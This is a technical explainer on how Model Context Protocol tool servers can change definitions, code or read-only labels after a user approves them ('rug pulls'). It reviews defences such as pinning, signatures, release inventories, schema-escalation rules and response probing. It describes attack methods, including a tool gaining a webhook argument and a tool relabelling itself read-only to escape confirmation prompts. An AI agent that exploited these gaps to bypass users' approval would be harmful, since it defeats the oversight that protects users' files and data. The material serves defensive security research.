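| dependency loaded at run time | misses it | blocks it only if the lock includes dependencies and the launcher obeys it | detects it if a call triggers the new behaviour |
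| remote code | misses it | misses it | detects it only if the replies or the user's own data change |

A client cannot hash a remote tool's code, because the server sends only definitions and replies, not the program that produces them. If the operator also sent a hash of that program, the client would normally have to trust the operator's claim that the server was running the same program.

According to *Same Name, Different Server*, the public registry keeps no versions of tool definitions, so its data can't reveal a change in a tool's behaviour. Of the servers with more than one registered version, 4.2% had moved to a different host, and the registry had no way to notify clients that had already installed them. The paper recommends that clients store the host's address on first use and alert the user if it changes. This wouldn't detect new code on the same host.

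### A refreshed list is not a new approval

An MCP server can send a `list_changed` notification to tell the client that its stored list of tools is out of date. *Unicode TAG-Block Concealment of Tool-Metadata Payloads in the Model Context Protocol* (2026) notes that this message is meant to make the client fetch the list again. The protocol doesn't require the client to ask the user about a changed definition, and a server can return a new definition without sending any notification.

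*SchemaCaps* (Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee, 2026) examined how products handle such a change. Its test server altered a tool called `read_file` mid-session, removing a restriction on which files the tool could open and adding an argument, `webhookUrl`, for an outside web address. The tool's name and description stayed the same, and the server announced the change properly.

The survey covered eight products. The researchers ran four of them, read the source code of one and relied on documentation for three. None of the six whose behaviour they could determine required new approval after a tool changed. VS Code, for example, links an approval to an identifier derived from the tool's name, so the approval remains valid after any change to the schema. Vercel's AI SDK can report that a definition has changed, but only if the developer switches the check on. The scanner mcp-scan compared only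 descriptions, and its developers later removed that check.

The documentation for Claude Desktop and Cursor didn't settle the question. Since July 2025, Cursor has asked users for approval again when the command that starts a server changes, but a server can change its tools without changing that command.

### What a signature proves

A hash reveals that a definition has changed, but not who changed it. Bhatt, Narajala and Habler (2025), in *ETDI*, proposed adding digital signatures to MCP. The provider signs the whole definition with a private key. The definition includes the tool's name, description, schemas and version number, and the permissions it needs. The client checks the signature with the provider's public key and then compares the definition with the one that the user approved:

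| Definition received | Client's response |
|---|---|
| invalid signature | rejects the tool |
| no earlier approval | asks the user |
| newer version | asks the user |
| same version, different content | records possible tampering and asks the user |
| older version | allows, warns or blocks, depending on policy |
| same version, same content | continues |

The older version needs care because it may contain a flaw that the provider has since fixed. As printed, the proposal's simplified code logs a warning in this case, then stores the older version as the approved one without requesting approval.

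A valid signature proves that the key holder issued the tool definition and that nobody has altered it since. The counterfeit `postmark-mcp` package could not have carried Postmark's signature. But a dishonest provider can still sign a false label.

Bhatt and colleagues illustrate rug pulls with a wallpaper tool whose provider changes the code so that it also uploads financial documents, but keeps calling it version 1.0. Their own proposal would probably miss this because the definition is unchanged, so the signature and the stored hash still match. They suggest that the definition also include a hash of the API contract, a formal description of the requests a service accepts, but the new code can upload documents without changing that contract. They report no measurements and leave comparing behaviour with declared permissions to future work.

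*Attested Tool-Server Admission* (2026) describes a system that checks a server's clearance before an agent may use it and limits each server to a list of permitted tools. The paper says the system is already in production. Ameur and colleagues note that the list identifies tools by name and that a separate monitor handles changed schemas. Clearance for individual tools and a way to revoke clearance are still future work, so a server that turned hostile after admission might keep its access for some time.

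### Comparing inventories between releases

Pinning and signing treat each tool separately, so they can miss a change in what the whole agent can do. *AgentRiskBOM* (Dutta and Moharir, June 2026) proposes an inventory for each release of an agent, modelled on the bill of materials that lists the packages in a piece of software. The inventory records the agent's tools and their permissions, what its credentials can access, which actions need approval, and what the agent logs.

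A program then compares the inventories of two releases. Suppose a note-reading agent gains a tool that can delete files. The definitions of its old tools still match their hashes, but the comparison shows that the agent can now write.

Dutta and Moharir wrote inventories for 13 open-source agents and introduced 33 changes, such as added permissions or removed approval steps. The program found all 33 and named each type of change correctly. This result is weaker than it sounds because they edited the inventories directly, so the program only had to find differences between two structured files. If a developer gives a tool the ability to write but doesn't update the inventory, the two files match and the program detects nothing. Dutta and Moharir acknowledge that the method depends on accurate declarations. It can establish only whether the declared permissions changed between two releases.

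### Which updates deserve a question?

Many updates give a tool no new power, so a client that prompts the user about every update wastes their attention. Ameur and colleagues propose prompting the user only when a new input schema would give the agent more authority.

One example is Desktop Commander, an MCP server with a tool for running commands. In version 0.1.34, `execute_command` accepted a command and a time limit and rejected any other field. Version 0.1.35 also accepted `shell`, which selects the program that interprets the command. Every old call still worked, so an ordinary compatibility check would have passed the update. But a user who had restricted commands for one shell could no longer be sure what those restrictions allowed in another. The tool's action class was execute in both versions, so a check for class changes would have passed the update too.

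Their rule compares the old schema, S, with the new one, S′. K is the set of arguments that decide what the tool acts on, where it sends data or how it runs. The client may keep the old approval only if

`π_K[S′] ⊆ π_K[S]`

Here π_K[S] is the set of values that S allows for those arguments, including the values that apply when the agent omits an argument. The rule has the same form as the escalation test, but it compares two declarations instead of a declaration and an effect. By default, K contains every argument, so a server can't avoid a question by giving a dangerous argument a harmless name.

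The researchers applied the rule to 604 releases of 39 server packages from January 2025 to September 2026. Among tools present in two successive releases, input schemas changed 1,197 times. The table shows how many approvals each rule would have required for existing tools.

| Rule | Approvals requested |
|---|---|
| ask about any change to the schema, description or title | 2,004 |
| ask about any change to the schema | 1,197 |
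| ask if the new schema allows more authority, or if the check can't tell (SchemaCaps) | 645 |
| ask unless old calls certainly still work | 617 |

The last two rules trigger prompts about equally often, but for different changes. Of the 580 changes that kept old calls valid, 412 allowed something that the old schema didn't. A compatibility rule would have accepted all 412 without a prompt. By the researchers' own judgement, at least 76 added or widened an argument that carries authority, such as a web address or a target project.

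The lower count comes with a risk, because SchemaCaps does not prompt the user when an update only edits the description or narrows the schema. An author could release hostile code together with such an edit. Full pinning would at least prompt the user to look at the update. Neither rule detects new code behind an unchanged definition.

### A safer label can remove a protection

A reduction in authority normally needs no approval. An app that gives up its access to the camera, for example, adds no risk for the user. But a read-only label reduces a tool's authority only if something enforces it.

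An invented tool, `tidy_notes`, merges duplicate notes. Its declared class is D₀ = {read, write}, and the user confirms every call. In the next release, the tool's author sets `readOnlyHint` to true, so the declared class shrinks to D₁ = {read}.

If a sandbox enforces the class, the client can make the notes folder read-only and apply the new label without asking for approval. This doesn't affect a tool whose label is true, but if the label is false, the tool's next write fails.

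If the label is only a hint, the tool can still write as much as it could before, but a client that skips confirmations for read-only tools now stops asking the user to approve its calls. Before the update, `tidy_notes` could change a note only after the user had agreed to the call. After the update, it can change any note without the user's agreement, even though its declared class has narrowed.

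| Change of label | If the class is enforced | If the label is only a hint |
|---|---|---|
| read-only to write | the tool would gain power, so the client should ask first | the tool's abilities stay the same, and the client starts asking before each call |
| write to read-only | the tool loses power, so the client can apply the change | the tool's abilities stay the same, and the client stops asking, so it should ask about the change |

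SchemaCaps suspends a tool if it loses its read-only hint or gains a destructive or open-world one, but not if it gains a read-only hint. Microsoft's two hashes leave out annotations, so they detect neither kind of change. ETDI would ask the user for approval again in both cases if the signed definition included the annotations.

A client can protect the user by keeping both labels until somebody has reviewed the new one. It uses the union, D₀ ∪ D₁, for confirmations, so it keeps asking if either label admits writing. It uses the intersection, D₀ ∩ D₁, for monitoring, so a recorded write raises an alarm if either label rules writing out. For `tidy_notes`, the user keeps the confirmation prompt and also finds out if the supposedly read-only tool writes. If the author really did remove the writing code, the only downside is some unnecessary prompts until the review.

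The same problem arises with `openWorldHint`, because a tool that relabels itself as closed escapes any rule that blocks open-world tools.

### ProbeID's repeated calls

If a remote server's code changes behind a constant definition, the client has only the replies to go on. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ProbeID*, published in October, compared a tool's replies to the same calls over time. The method has four steps:

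1. When somebody admits a trusted tool, ProbeID sends it generated test calls, called probes, and stores the replies.
2. Before a later use, it sends a random selection of the same probes.
3. It removes details that normally vary, such as timestamps, and scores each pair of replies from 0 (identical) to 1 (entirely different).
4. It accepts the tool if the average score is at most s + ε.

Here s is how much the tool's replies already varied at admission, and ε allows for chance:

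`ε = √(ln(2/δ) / (2m))`

Here m is the number of probes and δ is the permitted error rate, which the researchers set at 5%. With 32 probes, ε is about 0.24. With one probe, it is about 1.36, above the largest possible score, so a tool with a single probe always passes.

Chen and colleagues tested the stability of 59 read-only tools on 16 published MCP servers by repeating the same calls 11 times, the last after 77 days. Seven drifted beyond the variation they had shown at the start.

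| Tools | Difference from the first replies | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| current weather | 1.00 from the first day | new weather data |
| weather forecast | 0.48 to 0.71 from day 22 | new weather data |
| air quality | 0.23 to 0.29 from day 22 | new measurements |
| AWS documentation recommender | 0.10 after one day, 1.00 from day 55 | probably the service behind it, cause unknown |
| two file tools and one tool on a reference server | 1.00, 1.00 and 0.80 from day 22 | different error messages after a reinstallation |

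(The count leaves out three other tools, whose replies changed because of the test program or a renamed folder on the test machine.)

All seven tools kept the same recorded version throughout. The three reinstalled tools show how a tool can change without a new version number, even on the user's own machine. The researchers reinstalled the servers at the same versions, but a package the servers depended on accepted a range of versions of its validation library. The installer chose a different release of that library, which changed the wording of the error messages. A lock that included dependencies would have prevented this. No lock on the user's side could have kept the AWS recommender's answers the same, because they depended on an outside service.

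Chen and colleagues then applied one fixed acceptance rule, or gate, to the replies from day 77. It used at most 32 probes per tool and counted any difference between two replies as a full mismatch. The gate refused four of the 59 tools. Three of those had drifted, and the fourth was refused because a test program timed out. The gate accepted the other four of the seven drifting tools. Three of them had only one probe each, and the other varied so much at admission that no score could have failed it.

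The researchers say these figures are neither a detection rate for attacks nor a false-alarm rate. Nobody had shown that any of the seven changes was malicious, and a weather tool should give different answers on different days.

The figures also don't measure how often tools change their action class. A tool that reports new weather or rewords an error message is still reading. A tool that changes its action class without changing its replies is harder to detect. If `search_notes` returned the right notes but also deleted an old one, or uploaded them all, every probe could score 0. Chen and colleagues state that ProbeID can't detect side effects that never appear in a reply.

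Probes can also miss altered replies. In another experiment, an agent worked through 16 tasks using altered copies of four servers. Without the gate, it received wrong values in 15 tasks. With the gate, which used up to 512 probes per check, it still received them in nine. The remaining errors came from two tools whose probes never triggered the altered behaviour. One of these tools calculates with stored data, and the probes requested data that had never been stored. The benchmark scored every task as a success with or without the gate, so checking only whether the agent finished would not have revealed the wrong values.

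Probing also runs the tool, which is risky if its read-only label is false. A check of 512 calls could make 512 writes. Chen and colleagues advise limiting probes to read-only or sandboxed calls, but an untrusted tool's own label is poor evidence that it only reads. For a local server, a safer and more informative test would replay the same calls in a sandbox before and after each update while a monitor records file, process and network activity. That would compare action classes directly. Chen and colleagues didn't test this combination, and it wouldn't work for a remote server.

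### What strictness costs

A version lock blocks security fixes as well as attacks. Anyone who had locked the reference Git server before December 2025 would have kept the flaw that let `git_diff` overwrite files. A lock that included dependencies would have protected FutureSearch's engineer from the poisoned litellm release.

Waiting a few days before each update is a reasonable compromise. It helps against attacks that people discover quickly, such as the hijacked Postman packages, but not against a tool that shows no malicious behavior for months, and it delays urgent fixes.

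The owner of a locked server therefore needs a way to know when to update it. Microsoft's specification includes a regular search for known flaws in the packages that a server uses. If the search can't reach the database, it logs an error and returns an empty list, which looks the same as a clean result, so somebody has to read the log. None of the proposals described here measures how many fixes locked servers miss.

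Approval requests also take up the user's attention. For the popular third-party servers in Ameur and colleagues' sample, full pinning of schemas and descriptions would have triggered 1,895 approval requests over 228 updates, about eight per update. SchemaCaps would have triggered between two and three per update. For the official reference servers, full pinning would have triggered only about one request every three updates.

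A client could combine the questions for one update in a single dialog, but a list of eight changed tools is harder to read than a question about one. Ameur and colleagues warn that even their own rule would invite users to approve without reading, which is plausible, but they didn't test it on users. Bhatt and colleagues also list repeated approval as a problem for ETDI's design.

Since users have limited attention, a client should reserve approval prompts for changes that remove a protection or add an action class. It could show a spelling correction in a description as a notice, but only after comparing the old and new text, because some attacks change only the description. A false alarm about wording takes only a few seconds to dismiss, but a user who gets used to clicking "approve" may let an important change through.

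### Is it a hint or a contract?

In March 2026, the Model Context Protocol maintainers listed five open proposals for more annotations. Two were drafts, one by GitHub and OpenAI on trust and sensitive data, and the other on a broad set of annotations for governance and user interfaces. The other three were at an earlier stage, and each would add a single hint: `unsafeOutputHint`, `secretHint` or `trustedHint`.

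A Tool Annotations Interest Group was forming to consider the proposals together. Its participants came from companies including Microsoft, OpenAI, AWS, Cloudflare and Anthropic. There were six proposals, according to the group's undated charter on a Model Context Protocol site. The group can only make recommendations, and any change to the protocol must go through the normal proposal process.

One of the group's open questions is whether to allow runtime annotations, which could change between calls. They would suit a tool like `execute_sql` but make pinning harder, because a changed label would no longer be unusual. The client could instead pin the widest class that the tool may declare and reject any runtime label outside it.

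The maintainers suggest asking whether each proposed annotation is a hint or a contract. They say a contract belongs in the authorisation system, the connection or the program that runs the tool.

A promise that a tool will stay read-only after its next update is useful only if it is true, so by this test it is a contract. Adding a `willNotChange` hint to the protocol would therefore achieve little. A read-only credential enforces read-only access, at least on the service that checks it.

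### Who answers for a false declaration?

Neither the maintainers' post nor the group's charter says who is responsible if a tool labelled read-only deletes a user's files. The server's author is the obvious candidate because they made the false statement. But the specification tells clients not to trust annotations from untrusted servers, so the author could argue that the client should never have skipped the confirmation. The client's developer could reply that the user chose to trust the server by installing it.

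Responsibility for a declaration is clearer when an organisation makes the declaration itself. In the scheme Hsu and colleagues propose for banks, the institution that deploys an agent states which actions are permitted. The institution would presumably have to answer for that statement, whatever the tool's author had written.

Signed definitions would help settle such disputes by showing which key holder declared what. They don't show what the tool did, so the injured user would also need a record of its effects. Such records are often poor. Dutta and Moharir scored each of their 13 agents on whether someone could reconstruct an incident, based on its logs, how long it keeps them, and stored hashes of tool definitions. Coding agents averaged 34.6 out of 100, and agents that answer questions from retrieved documents averaged 21.0.
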